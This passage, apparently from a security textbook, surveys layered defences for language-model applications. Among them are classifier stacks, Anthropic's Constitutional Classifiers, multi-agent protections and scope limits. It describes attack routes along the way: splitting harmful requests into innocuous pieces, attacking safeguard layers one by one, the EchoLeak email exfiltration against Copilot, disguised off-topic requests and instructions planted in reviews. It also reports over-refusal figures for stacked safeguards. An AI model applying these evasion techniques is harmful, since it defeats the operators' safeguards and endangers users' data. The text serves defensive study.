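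Alotaibi and Ahmed stacked seven safeguards, any one of which could block a message, and tested the stack on 100 harmless prompts that resemble the study's harmful requests. They counted every prompt that got no answer, including those the model itself refused. Vicuna refused 8% with no safeguards and between 8% and 39% with one. Across the single-safeguard tests, 60% of the prompts were refused at least once, so the predicted rate for the stack was 60%, but the measured rate was 83%.

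The predicted 60% is below the 81% that would result if the safeguards refused prompts independently, so their false refusals overlapped. But the complete stack also refused 23 prompts that no safeguard had refused alone. Two of the safeguards change what the model reads, one by adding a warning and the other by altering the prompt, and together they can trigger refusals that neither causes alone. The stack refused 398 of 400 prompts from a public test of excessive refusal.

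Both sets of prompts were meant to look suspicious, so the rates for ordinary customers would probably be much lower, as they were in the Gandalf trial. The shop's rate would depend on what its customers ask. Testing the layers one at a time would miss any refusals that occur only when the layers run together.

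## Layered safeguards in deployed systems

Running several layers in a public product adds computing time to every request and causes some customers to be refused. The company also has to decide what each layer is for. A preventive layer stops an attack before it takes effect, as the shop's guard classifier does when it blocks a message. A detective layer notices an attack during or afterwards, for example by alerting staff to a run of failed refund requests. A containing layer limits the damage from an attack that gets through, as the cap on refunds does. OpenAI uses a similar mixture against people who misuse its models for hacking, combining trained refusals and classifiers for live requests with offline work to detect and disrupt threats.

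The attack success rate mostly measures how well safeguards prevent attacks, not how well they limit the damage. If the shop lowered its refund cap from $500 to $50, the same share of fraudulent requests might succeed, but each could cost the shop at most $50.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for one layered system, its Constitutional Classifiers. These are designed to stop users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what is allowed. Sharma and colleagues described the first version in January 2025. One classifier checked the user's prompt, and another checked the model's reply as it was produced, without access to the prompt.

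A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) described the system's successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They reported that the first version added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which made it hard to use widely. They also attacked the first version again and found two weaknesses, both involving harm that was visible only in the whole exchange. The input classifier let through some prompts that split a harmful request into pieces that each looked harmless. The output classifier let through some replies that looked harmless without the prompt.

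These disguises also make the model less capable, which is a drawback for the attacker. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but under two such attacks it answered 32.3% and 49% correctly. Cunningham and colleagues were worried by the gap between those two results, because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

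Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which judges the prompt and reply together. It first reads the prompt alone and can block it. If it doesn't, the model starts to reply, and the classifier reads each new batch of tokens along with the prompt and the reply so far. It can stop the reply partway through. The existing input classifier worked well when it could read both the prompt and the reply, so Anthropic did not need to train a new one. The safeguards needed 50% more compute after the change, because a larger classifier now had to read the replies.

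The new design did better in testing than the old one, despite having one layer instead of two. The old design's two classifiers each processed only half of the exchange and shared a blind spot, which a third classifier with the same restriction would probably have had too.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

To reduce the computation needed, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of the exchange classifier. The smaller one screens every exchange and passes on anything that looks at all suspicious, about 10% of traffic. The larger one then determines whether to refuse. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing time but doesn't by itself block a user, so developers can set a low threshold for flagging at that stage.

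The small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the larger one. If the larger one uses 1 unit per exchange and runs on a tenth of exchanges, the two stages together use 1/3 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.43 units per exchange on average. The first stage accounts for 77% of that. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier alone. A newer, more efficient second-stage classifier had already cut compute threefold, so the two-stage arrangement provided the smaller part of the saving.

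The drawback, as in the test by Majhi and colleagues, is that the second stage cannot stop an attack that the first stage fails to pass on to it.

The final version replaces the first stage with a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of numbers that the protected model produces internally as it processes and generates text. The model computes those numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

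When the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier also reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

A higher z means the exchange is more likely to be harmful, and the system refuses if z is high enough. Under the "or" rule in the Gandalf trial, by contrast, any one defence could block a message. Here, two moderate signs of harm can add up to a refusal, and a strong sign of harmlessness from one side can cancel a mild sign of harm from the other.

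Cunningham and colleagues tested such combinations on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. The probe and a separate classifier together let through fewer attacks than either did alone, and fewer than a pair of separate classifiers. The probe's scores also correlated less with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores did with each other. This fits Yang's finding that layers of different kinds complement each other better than layers of the same kind. However, the test used a fixed set of attacks. Cunningham and colleagues also chose the weights using the same data they used to measure the result, though this probably made little difference because equal weights did almost as well.

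### Red-team results, refusals and cost

Anthropic paid outside testers, known as red-teamers, to look for a single method for getting detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The table compares four systems, starting with a rebuilt version of the original pair of classifiers, and gives each system's compute use relative to that version.

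| System | Cost | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

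The fall in running costs is the clearest result. The final system adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model, assuming the rebuilt version cost about as much to run as the original, which added 23%.

The improvement in security is harder to judge because the testers found few vulnerabilities. At the old system's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities. Chance would produce two or fewer about one time in five, so the exchange classifier's result is weak evidence by itself. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old one, which makes a real improvement more likely. The difference between the final system and the two before it could easily be due to chance. The four systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the payments between tests.

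The more serious vulnerabilities gave answers to all eight questions. Testers found four of these in the old system, after an average of 27 hours' work by their own estimate, and one in the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. Nobody in the paid programme found one in the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. The final system withstood about 1,700 hours of testing without such a failure. This shows that it takes a lot of work to break, but a better-equipped attacker might still succeed, as the outside experts did against the two-stage system.

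Refusals also fell, from 0.38% of traffic for the first version in 2025 to 0.05% for the final system. Most of this fall did not depend on judging prompts and replies together, since the rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073%. The final system also refused slightly more than the two before it. Anthropic measured the final system's rate in a shadow deployment, running the classifiers on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on their results. The probe forwarded about 5.5% of that traffic, or roughly 110 exchanges for each one the system would have refused.

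An average refusal rate across all traffic can hide a higher rate for some users. Cunningham and colleagues note that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so chemists and biologists may have far more than 1 in 2,000 of their requests refused.

The low refusal rate also depends on the task. Few honest users ask about anything close to weapons, but a fraudulent request to the shop's assistant can look just like a genuine one. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, compared several kinds of detector for prompt attacks and found that the best one changed with the test data. They also found that a detector could be good at ranking prompts by how suspicious they were, yet catch few attacks once its threshold was strict enough to spare most honest users. The shop could copy Anthropic's two-stage design,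 but it might not get the same results.

### Hiding which layer blocked a request

Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, and their colleagues built a similar pipeline from open models. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) reports that the pipeline stopped every ready-made attack in one test but failed 71% of the time when the researchers attacked its layers one by one. Their main advice is to stop attackers from learning which layer blocked a request, since knowing this lets them work on each layer separately.

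A refusal should look the same whether it comes from a classifier or from the model itself. Response time can also reveal which layer refused, so McKenzie and colleagues suggest running a request through every stage even after one has flagged it. This gives up some of the saving from a two-stage design, in which most requests never reach the second stage. Identical refusals also mean that an honest customer who trips a filter gets no useful explanation. Secrecy doesn't help against people who practise on a similar pipeline of their own, so McKenzie and colleagues also advise companies not to release their safeguard models or closely related models.

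McKenzie and colleagues disagree with Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic about whether an output classifier should read the user's prompt. McKenzie and colleagues kept the prompt from theirs so that text which fooled the input classifier would not automatically fool the output classifier too. Cunningham and colleagues included the prompt because their classifier could not recognise some harmful replies without it. Each design has the weakness the other avoids, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that a developer could run both kinds together, although they did not test that.

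### EchoLeak

Securing an assistant that reads strangers' messages alongside private files is harder than keeping weapons advice from a user. The best-known example of the problem is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can search a company's email, documents and chats to answer an employee's questions. Researchers at Aim Security found that an email from outside the company could make Copilot send internal data to an attacker, without the employee clicking on anything. They told Microsoft in January 2025, and the flaw became public that June.

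Copilot already had several layers of defence, and the researchers got past all of them. The preventive layer was a classifier that looked for prompt attacks in incoming text. Two other layers should have contained any attack that got past the classifier by stopping data from leaving. Program code removed links to outside websites from Copilot's replies, and a browser rule limited the sites from which the page could load content.

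Aim Security demonstrated that an attacker could use the flaw to steal data. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and it reported no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a customer.

Two of the layers that failed were deterministic controls, which work only if developers have thought of every route the data could take. An attacker who finds a route the rules don't cover can use it every time. But once developers know about a gap, they can close it completely, whereas retraining a classifier usually only makes a particular attack less likely to work.

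### Four measures in a multi-agent system

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, September 2026) gives a much more favourable picture of layering. The study tested a system of six agents that analyse financial documents. Each agent is a language model with its own role and tools, and one of them, the orchestrator, assigns the work and assembles the results. An attack that reaches one agent can spread to others through their messages, which a filter on the user's input does not check.

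Paul and Nandy used 14 types of attack with 50 versions of each. An attack succeeded if it made an agent act outside its permitted role. They started with agents whose only protection was their system prompts, and added four measures:

- Signed messages carry a cryptographic signature and a record of where their content came from, and agents set aside anything unsigned.
- Boundary checks examine everything that enters or leaves an agent for the wrong format, excessive length or text that reads like an instruction.
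- Restricted tools limit each agent to the tools its role requires, through rules outside the model.
- Anomaly detection watches the pattern of messages for unexpected recipients, volumes or sequences.

The table gives the attack success rate when Paul and Nandy added each measure separately and then all four together. The last column is the average over the 14 types of attack.

| Added to the system prompts | User's input | Tool results | Messages between agents | Orchestrator's decisions | Average |
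|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | 31.2% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 21.0% |
| Boundary checks | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 18.1% |
| Restricted tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 26.1% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 21.7% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

Boundary checks contributed most overall because they worked best against attacks in tool results, which were the most successful kind at the start. Signing helped mostly with messages between agents, and anomaly detection with the orchestrator's decisions. The combination did far better than any single measure, none of which brought the average below 18%. Layers add most when they cover different channels, as these measures do.

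Restricting tools lowered the average least, but it may be more useful than the table suggests. Paul and Nandy report that it stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role, which limits what an attacker can do with an agent that has already gone wrong. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), published a month later, reports that broadly similar architectural limits on each agent cut attack success from 12.9% to 0.2%, and that extending them across agents cut it to zero.

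The anomaly detector runs alongside the agents without holding up their messages, so an alarm prevents harm only if something stops the agents' work in time. Counting every alarm as a failed attack can therefore overstate how many attacks were prevented.

Some of Paul and Nandy's figures are inconsistent. They report an overall success rate of 4.2% with all four measures, but their category rates average 3.2% under the same weighting that produces their starting figure of 31.2%. With 50 attempts for each type of attack, the categories should contain 150 or 200 attacks, but none of the four combined rates corresponds to a whole number of successes out of either total. Their explanation of the signing result is also incomplete. A signature proves which agent sent a message, but an agent that has already followed an attacker's instructions could presumably still sign its next message, so the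 fall from 31% to 2.8% is surprisingly large.

The test was easier to defend against than EchoLeak. Paul and Nandy revised their attacks to get past the system prompts, but then used the same fixed set against the four measures. Aim Security's researchers kept looking for a path through Copilot's actual layers. The models in the study, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, were also about two years old.

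The four measures added 225 milliseconds to a job that normally took 4.8 seconds. False alarms could matter more than this delay, because even a low error rate per message adds up when agents exchange many messages. The classifier in the boundary checks wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless content. If that rate applies independently to each of the 15 messages in a typical job, false alarms would interrupt about 29% of ordinary jobs (1 − 0.977¹⁵).

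### What companies report about current models

The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns against directly comparing results for defences at different layers, because studies use different agents, attacks and definitions of success. The same applies to the figures in companies' system cards.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's August 2026 test results for three versions of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in about 0.05% of direct attacks on the Sol version. Indirect attacks succeeded more often, with averages of 2.94% to 3.77% across the three versions. These figures are shares of attempts in OpenAI's test environments. They don't compare results with and without extra safeguards, so they don't measure how much OpenAI's outer layers add. OpenAI describes its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly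 more robust than Sol to jailbreaks, but that does not show how well it resists indirect attacks.

A Gray Swan benchmark with 1,804 existing indirect attacks in 37 scenarios allows a rough comparison between companies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against that model. The lowest rate for another company's model was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash from Google, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's specific protections against prompt attacks, but with its general misuse classifiers running. Other companies' models may have had additional safeguards. The evaluation was static because the attacks were fixed.

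Anthropic's card also compares results with and without safeguards. The main extra layer is a set of probes that inspect tool results for signs of an injected instruction before the model acts on them. In the browser test, Anthropic also turned on a classifier that can block dangerous actions. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All the models used extended thinking.

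| Test | Model | Without extra safeguards | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.05% (18 of 40) |
| | Opus 5 | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 0.39% (11 of 40) |
| | Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7 of 40) | 0.09% (5 of 40) |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Fable 5.1 | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
| | Opus 5 | 90.93% (40 of 40) | 18.21% (40 of 40) |
| | Sonnet 5 | 19.47% (36 of 40) | 15.76% (35 of 40) |
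| Computer use | Fable 5.1 | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) |
| | Opus 5 | 0.18% (1 of 14) | 0.18% (1 of 14) |
| | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 1.46% (4 of 14) |
| Browser | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |
| | Opus 5 | 2.09% (7 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |
| | Sonnet 5 | 0.28% (2 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |

In the coding and computer-use tests, the automated attacker Shade had 200 attempts at each scenario. It had trained on the coding scenarios it later attacked, which Anthropic considers more favourable to the attacker than real conditions. But it had trained against earlier Claude models, and the older coding attacker did not adapt when attacking the new ones. The browser test allowed 10 attempts per scenario, using attacks that people had first developed against Claude Opus 4.7.

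The probes were most useful in coding. Against the stronger attacker, they cut Fable 5.1's attack success rate per attempt by more than three quarters. But they protected only two more of the 40 scenarios, because an attacker with 200 attempts needs just one success.

The benefit of the probes also depended on the model they protected. In the same test, they cut Sonnet 5's rate per attempt by only about a fifth. Sonnet 5 was much harder to attack than Fable 5.1 without the probes, but slightly easier with them. A developer who chose the model first and the safeguards afterwards could end up with the weaker combination.

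The perfect browser scores should be read with some caution. Even if the 110 scenarios were a random sample of real ones, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.7%. The attacks were also developed against an older model, so nobody had designed them to get past the full set of layers.

Since the start of the year, resistance to attacks has improved most in computer use. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 found that attackers given 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of computer-use scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them. By September, the equivalent figure for Fable 5.1 was 2 of 14 scenarios, with or without safeguards. If the tests were similar, most of the gain came from the model itself, which left few successful attacks for the safeguards to block. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5,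 released three weeks after Fable 5.1, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's in every test of prompt attacks, although Opus 5.5 was more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

### When one safeguard weakens another

Fable 5.1 had poor results in coding because an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered some of the requests. Anthropic runs classifiers that check for misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and when the cybersecurity classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. This keeps the newer model's hacking ability from people who might misuse it, while honest users still get an answer.

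In the coding tests, however, the scenarios often triggered the classifier, which passed the requests to Opus 4.8, an older model that was easier to manipulate. With the older attacker, Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses, and attacks succeeded in 9.77% of those. None succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. With the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of requests and accounted for every successful attack, while Fable 5.1 resisted attack in all 2,826 requests it answered.

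These figures don't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted every attack. The classifier selected which requests went to the older model, and the attacks left for Fable 5.1 may have been easier to resist. But in the stronger test, Opus 5 and the earlier Fable 5 both failed on some requests that they answered themselves, so Fable 5.1 is probably more robust than either.

Switching to an older model did no measurable harm on Gray Swan's benchmark of fixed attacks, where the success rate was about 0.06% with the older model and 0.07% with Fable 5.1. In the browser test without extra safeguards, however, older models took over in about 16% of attempts, and those attempts accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

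## Limiting the topics and tasks an application accepts

A general assistant may write poems, fix code and explain tax law, while a shop's assistant only needs to deal with orders and products. Developers hope that limiting an application in this way will make it harder to attack, for three reasons. Off-topic requests should be easier to recognise, since a shop's customers rarely ask for poems. Fewer honest requests should resemble attacks, so filters can be stricter without refusing many customers. Attackers should also have fewer functions to exploit.

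Each benefit of a narrow scope depends on the circumstances. Attackers can attempt refund fraud without leaving the permitted topic, and they can make other requests look relevant. An IT help desk still gets honest questions about passwords, even if its purpose is narrow. Whether attackers have fewer abilities to exploit depends on how the developers impose the limit. A system prompt that tells a general model to discuss only orders leaves its other abilities intact, so anyone who gets past the instruction can use them.

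### Three chatbots that went wrong

In December 2023, users found that the chatbot of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, would write computer code. According to The Autopian's *Chevy Dealer’s AI Chatbot Allegedly Sold A New Tahoe For $1*, the chatbot also recommended a Ford and agreed to sell a new Chevrolet for a dollar. The Decoder reported that another user posed as a manager and got the chatbot to lower the price of a used car from $18,633 to $17,300. These accounts rest on users' screenshots.

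About a day later, The Autopian tried chatbots from the same supplier and found that they refused questions unrelated to cars. That restriction would have stopped the coding help but not the one-dollar offer, because haggling over the price of a car is a normal topic at a dealership. To prevent the offer, the developers would have needed to limit what the chatbot could promise.

In January 2024, a customer looking for a missing parcel got the delivery company DPD's chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how bad the company was. DPD blamed an error after a system update and disabled the AI part of the service, according to HRD's *AI chatbot calls DPD 'worst delivery firm in the world'*. The poem was about DPD, so a filter that checked only the topic might have allowed it. The developers also needed to limit the chatbot's tasks.

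Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information without being attacked or straying from its purpose. In November 2022 it told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers, and ordered it to pay Moffatt $812.02. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so it may not have used a language model, but a language model could easily make the same mistake.

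Topic restriction can therefore prevent only some of the harm an application might do. It could have stopped the code and perhaps the poem, but not the agreement to sell a car for one dollar or the wrong advice about fares.

### Fine-tuning a model for one task

Developers can limit an application's topics and tasks by training a model for a single task, stating the limits in the system prompt, adding an off-topic classifier, or replacing free text with fixed choices.

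Training is the most thorough of these methods because it can take abilities away from the model. *Jatmo* (Piet, Alrashed and colleagues, 2023) starts with a base model, which has learned to continue text but has not been trained to follow instructions. It uses GPT-3.5 to perform a task on about 400 harmless inputs, then trains the base model to produce the same outputs. The finished model receives only the data, such as a set of reviews, with no instruction.

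The Jatmo paper tests a separate model for each of seven tasks, including translation and summarizing reviews. It tries 13 attacks on each model, placed at the start, middle or end of the input. The best attacks succeeded 87% of the time on average against GPT-3.5 and less than 0.5% of the time against the Jatmo models. Their output quality stayed within 2% of GPT-3.5's. The drawback is that every task needs its own model, which rules out open conversation.

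The defence faced a fairly easy test. Ten of the 13 attacks were the ones that had worked best against GPT-3.5, and an attack counted as successful only if the model printed one particular word and nothing else.

Suri and McCrae (2025), in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested the method more rigorously, using a tool that recombines and rewords attacks. They trained three small base models to summarize product reviews, and attacks succeeded 10%, 11% and 25% of the time. They also trained GPT-3.5, which already followed instructions, on the same summaries, and attacks on it succeeded every time.

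This suggests that Jatmo's protection comes mainly from using a model that was never trained to follow instructions, and that narrow training adds little protection to one that was. The evidence is thin, though, because Suri and McCrae used only 72 attacks for each of two goals, and GPT-3.5 is much larger than the other models. The small models may have resisted some attacks because they were bad at following any instruction. They were still not immune, probably because the web pages used to train base models contain many instructions and examples of people following them.

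The shop's assistant has to follow customers' requests, so its developers could not use a model like Jatmo's. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) compared ways to make an instruction-following model refuse everything outside a chosen set of tasks. The table shows results for a Mistral model meant to accept six language tasks, such as summarizing. The familiar off-task requests were math and programming problems of kinds that the training-based methods had taught the model to refuse. The unfamiliar ones were general questions and requests.

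| Method | Allowed requests refused | Familiar off-task requests refused | Unfamiliar off-task requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning on example refusals | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training (refusing preferred to answering) | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit breakers (disrupting the model's internal activity on off-task requests) | 10% | 100% | 79% |
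| Probe reading the model's internal activity | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Fine-tuning nearly eliminated false refusals, but the model refused fewer unfamiliar kinds of off-task request than with the system prompt alone. It was trained on only two kinds of off-task request and seems to have learned to refuse those in particular. This is a security weakness because an attacker can choose a kind of request the developers did not think of. In other tests, fine-tuning did much better when the training examples were more varied.

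Yunis and colleagues also tried seven kinds of attack. The system prompt and fine-tuning performed poorly. Circuit breakers and the probe did better, but none of the four defences came close to stopping every attack.

### Limits set in the system prompt

A system prompt is the easiest way to restrict an application, and it works much better with some models than with others. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) wrote system prompts for 21 narrow assistants, such as one for a bank and one for scheduling medical appointments. Each prompt listed what the assistant should and should not do, with examples and rules for resisting manipulation.

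The off-topic requests were 3,351 factual exam questions. Another model rewrote each one to look relevant to the particular assistant while asking for the same information. Lei and colleagues also wrote 50 legitimate questions per assistant to measure false refusals. The table gives some of the results in English.

| Model | Legitimate questions refused | Off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
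|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.2% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.2% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.3% | 98.9% | 37.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.2% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 1.0% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 0.4% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

Most of these models easily recognised undisguised off-topic questions, which supports the idea that such questions stand out when an application has a narrow purpose. But several models missed them after a single automatic rewrite. Qwen-3 refused nearly every undisguised question but answered most of the disguised ones. Two of the best models resisted both kinds, so the weakness is not inevitable, and models have improved since 2025.

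Nobody revised the rewritten questions after a refusal, and Lei and colleagues report that further rewording got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to help with coding. A determined attacker would therefore succeed more often than the table shows.

Once a model has answered one disguised off-topic question, it can become more likely to answer others. In a test with a human-resources assistant, Llama-3.3 at first refused 69% of disguised questions. After it had answered one in the conversation, it refused 3% of them, and its refusal rate for plain off-topic questions fell from almost 100% to 53%.

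Lei and colleagues followed each user message with a reminder telling the model to go back to its system prompt. With Llama-3.3, refusals of disguised questions rose from 4% to 85%, while refusals of legitimate questions rose only from 0.4% to 1.7%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the reminder raised refusals of disguised questions from 37% to 94%, but the model also refused 43% of legitimate ones. A developer would have to test such a reminder on the particular model before relying on it.

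None of these studies isolates the effect of a narrower scope. Lei and colleagues had no unrestricted assistant for comparison, and Jatmo changed the type of model along with the task. The Gandalf trial came closest, since it ran the same models with broad and narrow purposes, but some of its defences changed with the purpose. A cleaner trial would give all attackers the same goal and randomly assign them to a broad or narrow version of one application, with the same model, filters and tools in both versions.

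### Off-topic classifiers

Developers can also use a separate classifier to detect off-topic requests. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) describes one that assesses the user's message together with the system prompt. This differs from detecting jailbreaks because an off-topic request may be harmless. Like the model it protects, the classifier can mistake a disguised request for a relevant one.

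A check on the answer avoids this particular trick. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, designed one with a mathematical guarantee. A general model proposes an answer y to the prompt x, and L(y|x) is the probability that it would give this answer. A small guide model, trained only on text from the permitted field, assigns the answer its own probability G(y) without seeing the prompt. The system releases the answer only if

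log₂(L(y|x) / G(y)) ≤ kN,

where N is the length of the answer in tokens and k is a threshold that the developers choose. If the answer fails, the system tries again, up to T times in total, and then refuses.

An answer that passes must have L(y|x) no larger than 2ᵏᴺG(y). The probability of releasing y in any one try is therefore at most 2ᵏᴺG(y), and over T tries it is at most

T · 2ᵏᴺ · G(y).

This limit does not depend on the prompt, so it holds whatever the attacker writes. G(y) is tiny for off-topic answers because the guide model was never trained on such text.

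Emde and colleagues tested the method on medical questions. When they chose k so that no off-topic answer in their test set could have a probability above 1 in 100,000, the system rejected 15% of legitimate answers. Its score on a medical benchmark fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. With a limit of 1 in 10 billion, the score fell to 47.7%.

The guarantee applies only to each answer separately, and there are so many possible off-topic answers that their combined probability could still be substantial. The guide model also evaluates answers without their questions. Emde and colleagues point out that "Once a year" is a sensible answer to a question about filing taxes but not to one about taking showers. A small guide model also cannot reliably distinguish a true statement from a similar false one, so it would probably have accepted Air Canada's wrong answer about bereavement fares.

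### Fixed choices instead of free text

The shop could replace the message box with buttons for tracking an order, returning an item or speaking to a person. Ordinary code would then enforce the limit, and customers would have nowhere to type an attack. The buttons don't help if the application also reads reviews or emails, where strangers can still write what they like.

Developers can restrict the output in the same way, for example by accepting only "damaged" or "not damaged" as the model's verdict on a returned kettle. The verdict then cannot contain unrelated text or a leaked address. But Piet and colleagues note that an attacker can still make a model produce a false answer in the correct format. If "damaged" triggers a refund, a dishonest customer could get one by manipulating the model into giving that answer.

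### Narrow tasks that involve reading hostile text

A program that summarizes reviews has a very narrow task, but that task requires it to read text written by strangers. *Defending against prompt injection with structured queries (StruQ) and preference optimization (SecAlign)* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a restaurant owner who plants instructions in a review to get the restaurant recommended. Because the review and the resulting summary are both about a restaurant, an off-topic check would not flag either.

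Restricting the task limits what the application should do with the text, but the text still reaches the model alongside the developers' instructions. Jatmo makes the model less likely to obey instructions in the text by using one that does not normally follow instructions. However, its tests measured whether attackers could replace the summary with an unrelated word, not whether they could make it more favourable. A fake review full of praise could make the summary more favourable without containing any instruction.

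The stakes are higher in other narrow tasks. WithSecure's *Domain-specific prompt injection detection* describes how a job applicant could try to extract other candidates' personal details from a recruiting assistant that has to read their application. *PIBench* (Roelofs, Schmitt and Eber, 2026) describes a test based on loan applications, where the applicant supplies the bank statement and may benefit from manipulating the model that reads it.

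### Legitimate requests near the boundary

A customer buying a kettle as a present might ask the shop's assistant for a short verse for the gift card. Another might ask whether limescale is bad for the kidneys. A strict limit would block both requests, but loosening it makes it easier for users to pass off unrelated requests for poetry or medical advice as shop business.

Published false-refusal rates probably understate this problem. Lei and colleagues kept only legitimate questions that all three reviewers agreed were within the assistant's purpose, which removed the doubtful cases. Some models still refused many of the clear ones, and refusals could vary with the user's language. With the reminder added, a Mistral model accepted 80% of legitimate questions in English, up from 73%, but only 19% in Hindi, down from 67%.

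Developers can limit an application's scope more precisely by training the model on both requests it should accept and requests it should refuse. Yunis and colleagues tried to restrict a model to summarizing news. Methods that involved training generally succeeded when the training data included other kinds of summary to refuse, but the system prompt alone did not.

A mistaken refusal does less harm if the application then passes the customer to a person. DPD's chatbot could not do that. According to International Business Times' *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears*, the customer had already failed to get information about the parcel, a transfer to a human or the call centre's number.

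## Limiting the data and actions an application has

Filters and topic limits usually depend on a model's judgement, but developers who restrict an application's capabilities assume that somebody will eventually manipulate the model. They build the rest of the application so that a manipulated model cannot do serious harm. If the shop's assistant cannot read other customers' orders, no wording can make it reveal them.

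Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose a strict rule in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*: once an application has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger any action with harmful side effects. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an assistant that can write to a database.

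The argument works only if the program enforces the limits correctly, the limits cover every harmful route, and the application is still useful with the access it has left. The attack success rate is a poor test of the limits because many attacks fail when the model ignores them, so the limits are never tested. *Bounded Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by assuming that the attacker already controls the model. Its test inserts the attacker's tool call directly and checks whether the surrounding code stops it. Some failures occurred because the rules did not cover a particular combination of actions.

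### Common limits and their weaknesses

The basic rule is least privilege, which means giving an application only the data and tools its task requires. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that an application never have more access than the person using it. They also suggest replacing general tools with narrower ones. For example, the standard command for finding files on many computers can also run programs on those files, so an assistant should get a tool that only searches.

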